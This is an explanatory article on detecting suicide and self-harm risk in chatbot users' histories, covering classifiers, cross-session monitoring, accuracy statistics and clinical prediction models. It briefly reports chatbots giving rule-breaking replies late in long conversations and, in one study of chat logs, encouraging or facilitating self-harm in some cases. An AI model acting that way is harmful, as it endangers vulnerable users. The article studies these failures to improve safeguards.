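# Detecting self-harm risk from a user's chat history: accuracy, false alarms and privacy

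## What is monitored, and the measures used to judge it

Self-harm risk detection in chatbots means searching what people type to an AI system for signs that they may hurt themselves or end their lives. Self-harm is any intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whether or not the person meant to die. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passing wish to a definite plan. A company can look for signs of either in one message, one conversation, or months of a person's messages. Searching a longer history lets the company connect more signs, but it also requires storing more data about people, most of whom are not at risk.

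Detecting self-harm risk in chats became a pressing question in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported a group of suits that US states filed in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into the product. In the same week the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. More than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) based on OpenAI's data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced its first safeguard that carries information about risk from one conversation into later ones.

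### The layers of a chat product

The most familiar part of a chat product that can respond to risk is the chatbot's own reply. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company began training its models in early 2023 to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help such as the 988 crisis line in the US. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a similar approach in December 2025. It rewards suitable answers during training and places a standing set of instructions, the system prompt, before every conversation. This layer has no separate alarm, so the model that writes the answer also has to detect the danger, and it becomes less dependable as a chat goes on. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer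 that breaks the company's rules.

A classifier is a second model, usually a small one, that reads the text and returns a score or a label instead of a reply. The one on Claude's website scans active conversations for possible suicidal ideation and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that violate its models' safety training. Some replies that should have been blocked were not, and OpenAI says this was usually because the classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes also using detection to move sensitive conversations to a safer model.

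Some classifiers monitor the chatbot's replies and ignore the user's messages. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) scores each reply for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships. The paper's rationale is that psychological harm depends on personal circumstances that a monitoring system cannot see, whereas the chatbot's words can be read directly. This is sensible for the paper's purpose, but it would miss a person in danger who is talking to a well-behaved chatbot. The paper's two-stage screening is more widely useful. A cheap model screens every reply and passes only the suspicious ones to a large language model for a second judgement. This cut calls to the large model by 73% on the test data and by 97% on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. A company with hundreds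 of millions of users probably needs a similar arrangement, because running a large model over every message several times is expensive.

Many chatbots also store notes on a user's preferences so that later replies fit better. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries separate from this general memory. These summaries are short, temporary notes about earlier safety-relevant conversations.

The remaining layers involve people. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. By May 2026 it also had human review for self-harm, which OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it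 may notify the contact and offers ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up and a request to check in, but no text from the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts.

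Trusted Contact works only for users who have set it up. An NPR producer who opened a new ChatGPT account in September 2026 saw no mention of the feature during account set-up, and it did not yet work in voice conversations. So a product may have all of these layers while a given user has only the first two or three.

### Message, conversation, user

A hypothetical user asks for help with her CV on the 3rd of the month and mentions that she has felt like a burden on her sister since losing her job. On the 14th, in a new chat, she asks how to find a good home for a healthy four-year-old dog, then which of her subscriptions she can cancel without notice. On the 20th, she asks for help with a letter thanking an old teacher for everything.

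No single message here would worry anyone, so a message-level classifier, which scores one message with little or no earlier context, has no warning sign to detect. A system that reads whole conversations can connect the dog and the subscriptions on the 14th, but the obvious conclusion is that she is moving house. Only a system that also has the remark from the 3rd and the letter from the 20th can identify someone who feels she is a burden, is giving away something she loves and is saying goodbye. Feeling like a burden is particularly important because, as the psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR, people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others.

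She may instead have found work abroad, which would explain the same messages just as well. If a chatbot had asked her a plain question on the 20th, her answer might have revealed more than any amount of scoring. The longer record makes the worrying explanation more likely but doesn't confirm it.

A user-level model gives one risk estimate for a person from many conversations like these. Cross-session monitoring is the broader term for anything that carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones, even without computing a score. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the same rationale for its own system: a request can look ordinary alone but mean something different when read with earlier signs of distress.

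The choice of unit also changes what an accuracy figure means. If a classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 300 harmless messages in a month has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In practice they won't be fully independent, because some people, such as crime novelists, will get far more false flags than others, and most people will get none. The error rate per message is therefore a poor guide to the error rate per person, which has to be calculated from real users' data.

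Tests of the chatbot's replies also give different results for single messages and longer conversations. In late 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that carried a clear risk, but in multi-turn tests the figures were 86% and 78% respectively. Length doesn't explain all of the drop, because the multi-turn tests included scenarios of varying severity and also graded whether Claude asked clarifying questions and avoided being overbearing. Still, the single-message figure alone would give too favorable a picture of the models' performance.

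### Counting right and wrong flags

Most of the accuracy measures come out of a single table. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in some week, and a clinician who reads every word concludes that 20 of them are expressing suicidal thoughts. Those 20 are the cases, and the clinician's verdict is the standard for judging the system. The system, working alone, flags 114 people. (All the numbers are invented, and the share of cases is much higher than on a real chatbot, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

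| | Cases | Not cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is how common the condition is before any test: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

**Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.

**Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 882 of 980, or 90%. The other 98 are false positives.

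**Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged people who are true cases: 16 of 114, or 14%.

The **positive likelihood ratio (LR+)** is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a case. It equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Before the flag, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. After it, they are 8 to 49, the same as the 16 to 98 in the top row of the table.

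Papers on AI usually write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for PPV.

This system judges 90% of non-cases correctly, yet 86% of its flags are wrong (a PPV of 14%). Non-cases outnumber cases 49 to 1, so the 10% of non-cases it wrongly flags outnumber the cases it correctly flags. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, stress that sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable for a given test, while PPV changes with the base rate. If the same system screened 1,000 patients of whom 200 were cases, it would flag 160 of the cases and 80 of the non-cases. Its PPV would rise to 67% because cases are more common in that group.

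Akpinar and colleagues report an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76 for their two-stage system, on replies that a human had labelled. Because the behaviours are rare, they selected replies for labelling so that the sample would include enough positives. This was a reasonable way to save annotators' time, but precision would very likely be lower on ordinary traffic, where a much smaller share of replies contain the behaviours.

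Most systems produce a score, and a person chooses the **threshold** above which the system flags or acts. If the threshold were raised in the invented example, the system might flag only 10 of the cases and 20 of the non-cases. PPV would rise from 14% to 33%, but the system would miss six more people in trouble. Monaghan and colleagues show the same trade-off in real data from a prostate cancer test, where nearly doubling the cut-off lowered sensitivity from 98% to 72% and raised specificity from 16% to 57%.

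The right threshold for a flag depends on what the flag triggers. The 2024 article *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues, in response to critics who dismiss prediction models for their low PPV at one threshold, that the threshold should be based on the benefit of a correct flag and the harm from each kind of mistake. This suggests using several thresholds for a chatbot. It can show a helpline banner on weak evidence, since showing one to the wrong person causes only brief irritation, but it needs stronger evidence before messaging a user's mother.

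Researchers often want a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, and the usual one is the **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC compares one case with one non-case, so it doesn't reflect how rare cases are, and most flags can be wrong even when the AUC is high. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 and one person in 1,000 is a case. On average, 5% of the other 999, or about 50 people, will score higher than that person. A threshold low enough to flag the one case will also flag those 50, so the PPV will be about 2%.

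Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, studied the records of 1.6 million patients in Maryland, with death by suicide as the outcome. All their models flagged patients whose estimated probability of suicide exceeded 50%. For patients with hospital records, they first trained a model on equal numbers of people who had died by suicide and people who were alive. It had an AUC of 0.897 and flagged 79% of those who died (its sensitivity), but only 1.4% of the patients it flagged had died by suicide (its PPV). They then trained a model on the full sample, in which one patient in 436 had died by suicide. The AUC was similar, at 0.913, but the PPV rose to 71% and the sensitivity fell to 14%. Someone who saw only the AUCs would think the two models performed much the same, although the first would overwhelm a clinic with false alarms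 and the second would miss about six in seven deaths.

The difference probably arises because a model trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases learns that half of all people are cases, so it greatly overestimates the risk for real patients and puts many more of them above 50%. This is a failure of **calibration**, the agreement between estimated risks and actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about ten of every 100 people given an estimate of 10% should have the outcome.

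**External validation** means measuring a model's performance on data that wasn't used to build it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that a model often performs very well on its original data and much worse on new data, even from the same population, partly because it has fitted quirks of the first sample. They also object to calling any model "validated", because performance varies with the place, the period and the people. A model built on hospital records or public forum posts therefore needs to be tested on private chats before anyone relies on its published accuracy there.

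## Detecting distress now versus predicting a later act

An accuracy figure also depends on what the system is supposed to find, and people use the word "risk" for several things. Risk detection means recognising that a person is expressing suicidal thoughts or intent now. Risk prediction means estimating the chance that a person will harm themselves within a stated future period. A clinician can check a detection today by reading the conversation, but checking a prediction means waiting until the period is over and then finding out what happened to the person, which a chatbot company usually has no way of doing.

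### Four targets

A system could try to detect an expression of suicidal ideation or a stated plan, or to predict a later suicide attempt or death by suicide. *About Suicide Prevention*, a page from the CDC, the US public health agency, defines an attempt as an act of self-harm that a person carries out with any intent to die and survives.

Suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicide attempts, which are much more common than deaths by suicide. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025. It estimated that 5.3% of adults (13.9 million) had seriously thought about suicide in the previous year, 1.8% (4.9 million) had planned it, and 0.9% (2.3 million) had attempted it. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the rates were about two to three times as high, at 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%. The CDC counted 48,824 deaths by suicide in 2024.

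| Target | People in the US in one year | For every 1,000 people with serious thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious thoughts of suicide | 16.5 million | 1,000 |
| A suicide plan | 6.2 million | about 375 |
| A suicide attempt | 3.0 million | about 185 |
| Death by suicide | 48,824 | about 3 |

The last column is approximate because it combines data from two different years and assumes that everyone who planned, attempted or died also had serious thoughts in the same year. But no plausible correction would eliminate such a large gap.

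Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, all of whom have told the chatbot about serious thoughts of suicide. Its PPV for detecting ideation is 100%. If these people resemble those in the survey, about three of them will die by suicide within a year. The system's PPV for predicting death is therefore about 0.3%, and the other 997 flags are false positives. Both figures are accurate, so a company could truthfully advertise the first while a critic quotes the second. The 997 people are still in distress, so it is reasonable to offer them support, though not to treat each of them as an emergency.

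A stated plan is probably a stronger sign of danger than a wish to die. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 8.5 times as high for people who had made plans or threats as for those who had not. For people who had expressed a wish to die, the odds were 3 times as high. Only four studies covered plans and two covered a wish to die, so the exact numbers could easily change.

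Even estimates of how many people have suicidal thoughts vary by survey. CDC's *Suicidal Thoughts & Behavior* reports that 20% of US high school students in 2023 said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 10% reported an attempt. The 10% figure is more than three times SAMHSA's rate of attempts for adolescents. The surveys cover slightly different ages and years, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. The setting and the wording of the questions probably matter a lot.

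None of the four targets includes self-injury without a wish to die, which is also common. SAMHSA asked adolescents about it for the first time in 2025, and 11.2% reported doing it in the past year. Another 5.6% did not want to answer. A company has to decide whether its system should look for self-harm in general or only for suicidal thoughts and acts, because the two groups only partly overlap.

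### The prediction horizon

Every prediction needs a prediction horizon, which is the future period it covers. Without one, a claim that someone is "at risk" can never be shown to be wrong. Whether a flag counts as correct also depends on the horizon. If a system flags a man today and he attempts suicide in ten days, the flag is a true positive for a one-month horizon and a false positive for a one-week horizon.

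Predicting over a short period is more useful for deciding what to do tonight, but the event is much rarer in that period. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a US rate of 13.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2024. At that rate, about one person in 7,300 dies by suicide in a year, and about one in 380,000 in a week.

Clinical research has mostly used long follow-up periods. The follow-up studies from which McHugh and colleagues calculated a PPV lasted nine years on average. *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which less than 1% of research on risk factors for suicide covered a week or less, the period clinicians care about most when making urgent decisions. This research barely covers the timescale relevant to a chatbot company that wants to alert a relative within the hour.

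For self-injury without suicidal intent, the time to intervene may be even shorter. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* reports that people typically go from the thought to the act in 1 to 30 minutes. OpenAI's human reviewers aim to finish a case in under an hour, which would often be too late to prevent the injury.

### Ideation can rise and fall within hours

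Researchers used to ask people about suicidal thoughts at intervals of months or years, so they knew little about how the thoughts change within a day. Smartphones let them ask much more often, as Kleiman and colleagues did in two studies. The first recruited 54 adults through Reddit forums, all of whom had attempted suicide in the past year, and followed them for 28 days. The second followed 36 psychiatric inpatients during their hospital stay. Four times a day, at random moments four to eight hours apart, an app prompted participants to report how strongly they wanted to die by suicide, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge. They answered just over 60% of the prompts.

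In both studies, more than a quarter of the ratings differed by at least one standard deviation from the same person's previous rating a few hours earlier. The standard deviation was calculated separately for each person, so this result alone doesn't show that the changes were large. But in the study of 54 adults, the typical change between consecutive ratings was about 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 12. Changes within individuals made up roughly half of all the variation in that study and a third in the hospital study. The rest came from lasting differences between people, which are the only part a score built over months can capture.

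Hopelessness and loneliness also rose and fell within hours, as did the feeling of being a burden, which only the larger study measured. People who felt these things more strongly tended to report stronger ideation at the same moment. But once the researchers accounted for a person's current ideation, none of these feelings helped to predict the next rating. The remark about being a burden in the earlier example of the woman with the CV and the dog should therefore count for less, since it was 17 days old by the time she wrote to her old teacher.

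Episodes of suicidal thinking look shorter when people are asked about them more often. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) used data from volunteers who were sometimes prompted every few hours and sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. A severe desire to die lasted an estimated 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced prompts, but 1.4 hours based on the frequent ones. Suicidal intent was briefer than desire. According to Harvard University's *tracking rapidly changing patterns of suicidal thought* (2023), desire is the best guide to later intent for only about two to three hours.

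*Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that used repeated prompts and also found that ideation often rose or fell sharply within a few hours. In *The Short-Term Course of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Individuals Seeking Psychiatric Treatment*, patients' thoughts of self-injury shifted by at least one standard deviation in 23% of surveys less than two hours apart. Most of these studies followed people already known to be at high risk, so the pattern may differ among chatbot users in general.

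A man who has two severe episodes a week, each lasting 1.4 hours, is in a severe state for less than 2% of the week. A score built from months of his messages may correctly place him among the users at highest risk without showing whether he is in a severe state tonight. *Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* describes this as the difference between identifying "who" is at risk and "when". A long history mostly helps with "who". An urgent alert also requires knowing "when", and for that the last few hours of messages probably matter more than the previous six months. A frightening message from the morning still matters even if the user sends a calm one at noon.

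Chat logs are also a much patchier record than these surveys. The researchers chose the survey times at random, whereas chatbot users choose when to write. Some people may write only when they feel desperate, and others may stop writing when they feel that way.

### People who die without having reported ideation

Even a perfect detector of expressed suicidal ideation will miss people who never express it. Of the people in McHugh and colleagues' studies who died by suicide, about 60% had not expressed ideation when assessed. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was nearly 80%. But these assessments were done at the start of a follow-up period that often lasted years. McHugh and colleagues think the ideation probably emerged closer to the death in many cases, which fits with how quickly it can change. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people who die by suicide deny suicidal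 thoughts the last time anyone asks.

*Eight 'truths' about suicide* cites the UK's National Confidential Inquiry, which finds that about 73% of people who die by suicide had no contact with mental health services in the preceding year. Among the others, 83% of the ratings staff made with a risk assessment tool at the last contact were "no risk" or "low risk". A low rating doesn't mean the patient denied having suicidal thoughts, because the clinician may have heard about them and judged them not to be dangerous. The 83% figure also covers only people who died. Patients rated as high risk probably received more care, and some may be alive because of it.

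Other people may not have disclosed suicidal thoughts because nobody asked. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the Swedish medical records of people who had died by suicide. Only 24% had any note of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in their specialist physical-health records from the last two years of their lives, even though the researchers counted passing wishes for death. Roughly a third had seen a doctor in specialist physical healthcare in their last month, but most had no assessment of suicide risk.

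A chatbot can ask about self-harm at any hour, so it may hear from some people whom nobody else has asked. It will have more difficulty detecting risk in people who deliberately hide their intent.

### Suicidal statements in 19 people's chat logs

Anyone who builds or tests a detector has to define exactly what counts as a suicidal statement. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, did this for conversations with real chatbots. They collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot and whose chats showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs held 391,562 messages, so the researchers had a language model do most of the reading. The model scored how well each message matched a description, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. The researchers counted a message as a suicidal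 statement only if it scored at least 9.

Under their rules, a message counts if the user explicitly expresses a present or future desire, intention or plan to die by suicide or to seriously injure themselves. They exclude past intent, other people's self-harm, figures of speech such as "dying of laughter", and text the user isn't addressing to the chatbot, such as song lyrics.

The model flagged 81 messages. Two of the researchers read all of them and confirmed 69, a positive predictive value of 85%. Only three of the 19 users wrote five or more of these messages.

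The study can't show how many suicidal statements the model missed. The researchers checked ten randomly chosen messages and found no misses, but suicidal statements are so rare that ten random messages would hardly ever contain one. They also needed many rounds of revision to help the model tell role-play from sincere statements, and they warn that users may use euphemisms for suicide.

Moore and colleagues also looked at what the chatbots wrote in the next few messages. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. This last figure is uncertain because human raters checked ten chatbot messages that the model had labelled this way and agreed with only three of the labels.

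One of the 19 users died by suicide, but the researchers had little information about participants' later mental health. The 85% figure therefore measures how well the model detected explicit statements, not how well those statements predict an attempt or a death.

### Hard cases

A novelist asks for help with a character's farewell letter. The letter doesn't count under Moore and colleagues' rules because the novelist isn't speaking for herself. But the classifier on Claude's website also looks for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so a flag that would be a false positive under Moore and colleagues' definition would be correct under the classifier's. She might still be writing about herself, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

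Suppose a bereaved man writes for hours about his brother, who died by suicide. A crude filter would react to many of his words, but they don't count because they concern someone else. A prediction model might reasonably include the loss as a risk factor for the coming year, but an urgent alert tonight would be a response only to his grief. If he adds that he wants to die too, that message counts immediately.

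If a woman describes her own suicide attempt from six years ago, the rules exclude it. That makes sense for detecting present intent, but discarding the information would be a mistake when predicting a later act. In a study by Kleiman and colleagues, 54 adults who had all attempted suicide within the past year reported at least some desire to die in just over half of their ratings. Her attempt is much older, so those results may not apply to her. But a user-level model could record the attempt once, as history, without raising an alarm every time she talks about her recovery.

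If a man writes most weeks for four years that he wants to die, without ever mentioning a plan, each message is a true positive for ideation, but the two-hundredth flag adds almost no information about whether he will act beyond the first hundred. His ideation may also vary more than is apparent from his weekly messages, since Kleiman and colleagues found that people with higher average ideation also had larger swings. *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*, which summarises the review by Kivelä and colleagues, suggests that variability may be a more reliable sign of risk than the severity or duration of ideation alone. If this tentative finding is right, a system should give most weight to changes from his usual pattern, such as a first mention of a plan. He still deserves a caring reply in weeks when nothing has changed.

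A student who used to mention suicide every few days might write only about her coursework for three weeks, leaving a detector with nothing to flag. She may have recovered, found a therapist, grown tired of helpline banners, or decided to keep her thoughts to herself. *Eight 'truths' about suicide* notes that some people appear to improve before their death.

Her silence is weak evidence of safety. Based on the pooled figures from McHugh and colleagues, when a person doesn't express suicidal ideation at an assessment, the estimated odds of later suicide fall by about 30% (0.59 / 0.86 = 0.69). Those figures don't come from people who had talked about suicide and then stopped, so they are only a rough guide to her case. Her silence isn't good evidence of danger either. Only about three in 1,000 people with serious thoughts of suicide die by suicide in a year, so the great majority of those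 who go quiet do so for reasons other than an impending suicide.

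## How accurately clinical models predict suicide and self-harm

Health records offer the best test of whether anyone can predict self-harm, because they show what happened to people afterwards. A researcher can give a model patients' records up to a past date, have it estimate each person's risk, and then check hospital and death registers to see who later harmed themselves.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models from 86 papers, the earliest published in 1966. The data covered about 20 million people, of whom 106,902 died by suicide. In the 36 cohort studies, which follow a defined group of people over time, the pooled positive predictive value (PPV) was 2.8%, so about 97 of every 100 people rated as high risk did not die by suicide during the study. This figure probably overstates the models' accuracy,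 because the analysis used each model's results on the data it was built from.

Corke and colleagues found no sign that newer models did better than older ones. Machine-learning models used 26 risk factors on average, compared with 6.5 for other statistical models and scales. The machine-learning models seemed to predict somewhat better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### What 53 machine-learning studies found

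Many more machine-learning studies have appeared since then. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) searched for studies up to April 2025 and included 53, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. It excluded studies that relied on people's own reports, so every outcome was either a death by suicide or self-harm treated in hospital.

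| Outcome | Study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm | Case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Either | Cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

Suppose 70 of a health service's 10,000 patients will die by suicide during the follow-up period, which is the average rate in the cohort studies (0.7%). A model with the accuracy in the top row would flag about 32 of the 70, along with about 500 people who will not die by suicide. It would rate the other 38 as low risk.

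Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for either of their two main proposed uses. The first is screening, where patients flagged by a model get a fuller assessment. The team judged that the models fully met only one of 12 accepted principles for a screening programme, an adequate understanding of how common the condition is and whom it affects. The second use is deciding who gets intensive treatment. Most of the treatment would go to people who would not have harmed themselves, and most people who later harmed themselves would not receive it. The team wants hospitals to offer every patient who has self-harmed an assessment of their needs, treatment for the problems that can be changed, and proven aftercare.

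Some of the team's choices affected these figures. When a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flagged the top 5% of patients, which pushes specificity towards 95%. When a study reported several prediction horizons, they used the longest, which gives the most favourable PPV. They rated only three of the 53 studies at low risk of bias.

The 6% PPV for suicide is an average of 12 cohort results from very different groups. Five had a PPV of just 0.3%. The highest, 38%, came from a Danish study in which 5% of the sample had died by suicide, far above the rate in any general population. The rate was that high because the researchers had combined people who died by suicide with a sample of the general population.

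### How the choice of comparison group inflates accuracy

This problem is most extreme in case-control studies. Researchers start with people who already have the outcome and add a comparison group, often of equal size. This is an efficient way to study a rare event, but PPV depends heavily on how common the event is in the data, and in these studies the researchers choose that proportion.

One of the 53 studies used blood counts to compare people in Turkey who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Of its 218 participants, 45% had attempted suicide. The model had a sensitivity of 78%, a specificity of 88% and a PPV of 84%, but its LR+ was only 6.2. The same LR+ would give a PPV of about 12% in a group where 2.1% of people self-harm, which was the average in the cohort studies.

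By contrast, a US model that Simon and colleagues published in 2018 predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. Its LR+ was 11, so a flag from it changed the odds much more than a flag from the Turkish model did. But its PPV was 0.3% because suicide within 90 days is so rare, and comparing the two models by PPV alone would wrongly favor the Turkish one.

Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by recalculating the PPVs with base rates from the cohort studies. Without the correction, the case-control PPV in the table would be something like 80% instead of 16%. The correction is probably incomplete because they counted studies like the Danish one as cohort studies, so the 0.7% base rate for suicide and the 6% PPV may both be too high.

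Some studies also make an unrealistically easy comparison, which recalculating the PPV can't fix. It is much easier to distinguish people who have attempted suicide from healthy people than to predict which of two patients at the same psychiatric clinic will make an attempt. This probably explains much of the gap in sensitivity between the case-control studies (82%) and the cohort studies (45–46%). The cohort figures are a better guide to real use, and those models missed more than half of the cases.

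### A transformer for veterans leaving hospital

A newer type of model has the same limits. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, to analyze each patient's medical record as a sequence of events. Their data covered 414,043 discharges of US veterans from psychiatric units and included more than 70,000 possible predictors, such as diagnoses, medication, and problems like isolation or unstable housing that a language-processing system had found in clinicians' notes. They trained the model on the earlier 70% of discharges and tested it on the remaining 126,800.

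These were the results when the model flagged the 5% of discharges with the highest estimated risk:

| Prediction horizon | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 41% | 0.19% |
| 30 days | 37% | 0.39% |
| 90 days | 34% | 0.82% |
| 180 days | 45% | 1.6% |

For the 180-day horizon, this means the model flagged about 6,340 discharges, and roughly 100 of them were followed by a death by suicide. About 125 more suicides followed discharges that the model had not flagged. The suicide rate was highest in the first week after discharge, at roughly eight times the rate between three and six months. The one-week PPV was still the lowest, because few people die by suicide in any single week, even the first.

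Many of the people wrongly flagged for suicide were unwell in other ways. At a looser threshold with a 30-day horizon, only 0.3% of flags were correct for death by suicide, but 2% were correct for a suicide attempt, 33% for suicidal ideation and 43% for major depression. The model might therefore be useful to a service that wants to find distressed patients.

However, the paper reports an AUC of 0.64, while the sensitivities at its three thresholds imply an AUC of at least 0.83, so one of these results must be wrong. The AUCs may still be comparable with one another, and they suggest that the clinicians' notes helped very little, since adding social problems, psychiatric symptoms and pain from the notes raised the AUC only from 0.629 to 0.640.

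### Five models that held up

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more optimistic about the field's best models but sharply critical of the rest. They reviewed 167 models, including ones built with ordinary regression. Only 17% came with enough detail for other researchers to calculate a person's risk, and only 14 (8%) had been externally validated. The team rated all 167 models and 27 of the 29 external validations as having a high risk of bias.

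The most common fault was failing to check calibration properly. Many studies were also too small. The median number of people with the outcome was 137, while the median number of candidate predictors was 150. With so many predictors, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

Some of the models could never work in a clinic. Several research teams used information recorded right up to a suicide attempt, or defined the prediction period by counting backwards from it, but nobody knows in advance whether or when an attempt will happen. Other teams compared people who came to hospital after an attempt with people who came for other reasons. To use such a model to predict attempts, a clinician would first have to know who would end up in hospital. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with chat logs, for example by comparing people's last messages before an attempt with random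 messages from other users.

Five of the 167 models had adequate discrimination (how well a model ranks people by risk) and adequate calibration in external validation. One was OxMIS, which estimates the one-year risk of suicide for people with severe mental illness. The other four, by Simon and colleagues, predict suicide attempts or deaths within 90 days of a mental health or general medical visit. Researchers had externally tested the calibration of only six models, so few qualified mostly because few had been tested.

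The five models also have weaknesses. Simon and colleagues' models for suicide death predicted two to four times as many deaths as occurred in the small group of patients with the highest estimated risk. The review rated only two validations as having a low risk of bias, and both were of OxMIS. The evidence for the other four models comes from studies it rated as having a high risk of bias. Seena Fazel, one of the review's senior authors, also helped develop OxMIS.

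Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues have since used Swedish data to rebuild OxMIS as two models, which they tested in Finland (*Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, 2026). The AUC was 0.68 for people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 0.77 for people with bipolar disorder. Calibration was generally good, but both models overestimated the highest risks. Among patients with an estimated risk of at least 5%, about one in 11 with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and one in 50 with bipolar disorder died by suicide within a year. The team therefore recommends capping every estimate at 5%.

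### Why the two reviews disagree

Both reviews cover Simon and colleagues' 2018 model for predicting suicide after mental health visits, and they don't disagree about its results. Spittal and colleagues use it to illustrate how treatment would go to the wrong people, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues count it among their five good models.

Part of the difference is in how they measure success. A perfectly calibrated model can still have a very low PPV, because if a clinic flags patients whose estimated risk is accurate but small, most of those flags will be false positives. Fazel and Aida Seyedsalehi make this point in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* and argue that models should give clinicians probabilities instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. They compare this with the Framingham score, which estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease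 within ten years.

This is a good defence of the model as a source of information, but it doesn't help a clinician who has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit someone to hospital. That decision needs a threshold, so false positives matter again.

The reviews also chose different models. Spittal and colleagues averaged the results of 53 machine-learning studies, most of them with a high or unclear risk of bias. OxMIS isn't included because it uses ordinary regression. We can learn little about the best models from an average of many weak studies, but it does suggest the poor results a hospital could expect if it picked a published model without checking it carefully.

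The most important disagreement is about what predictions should be used for. In the example of 10,000 patients, the model flagged about 32 people who would die by suicide and 500 who would not, or about 16 false positives for each correct flag. If a service responds to flags with compulsory hospital admission, it might accept only five unnecessary admissions for each one that reaches someone who would otherwise die, so using the flags would do more harm than good. If it responds with a phone call, it might accept 50 unnecessary calls for each such person, and the flags would be worth using.

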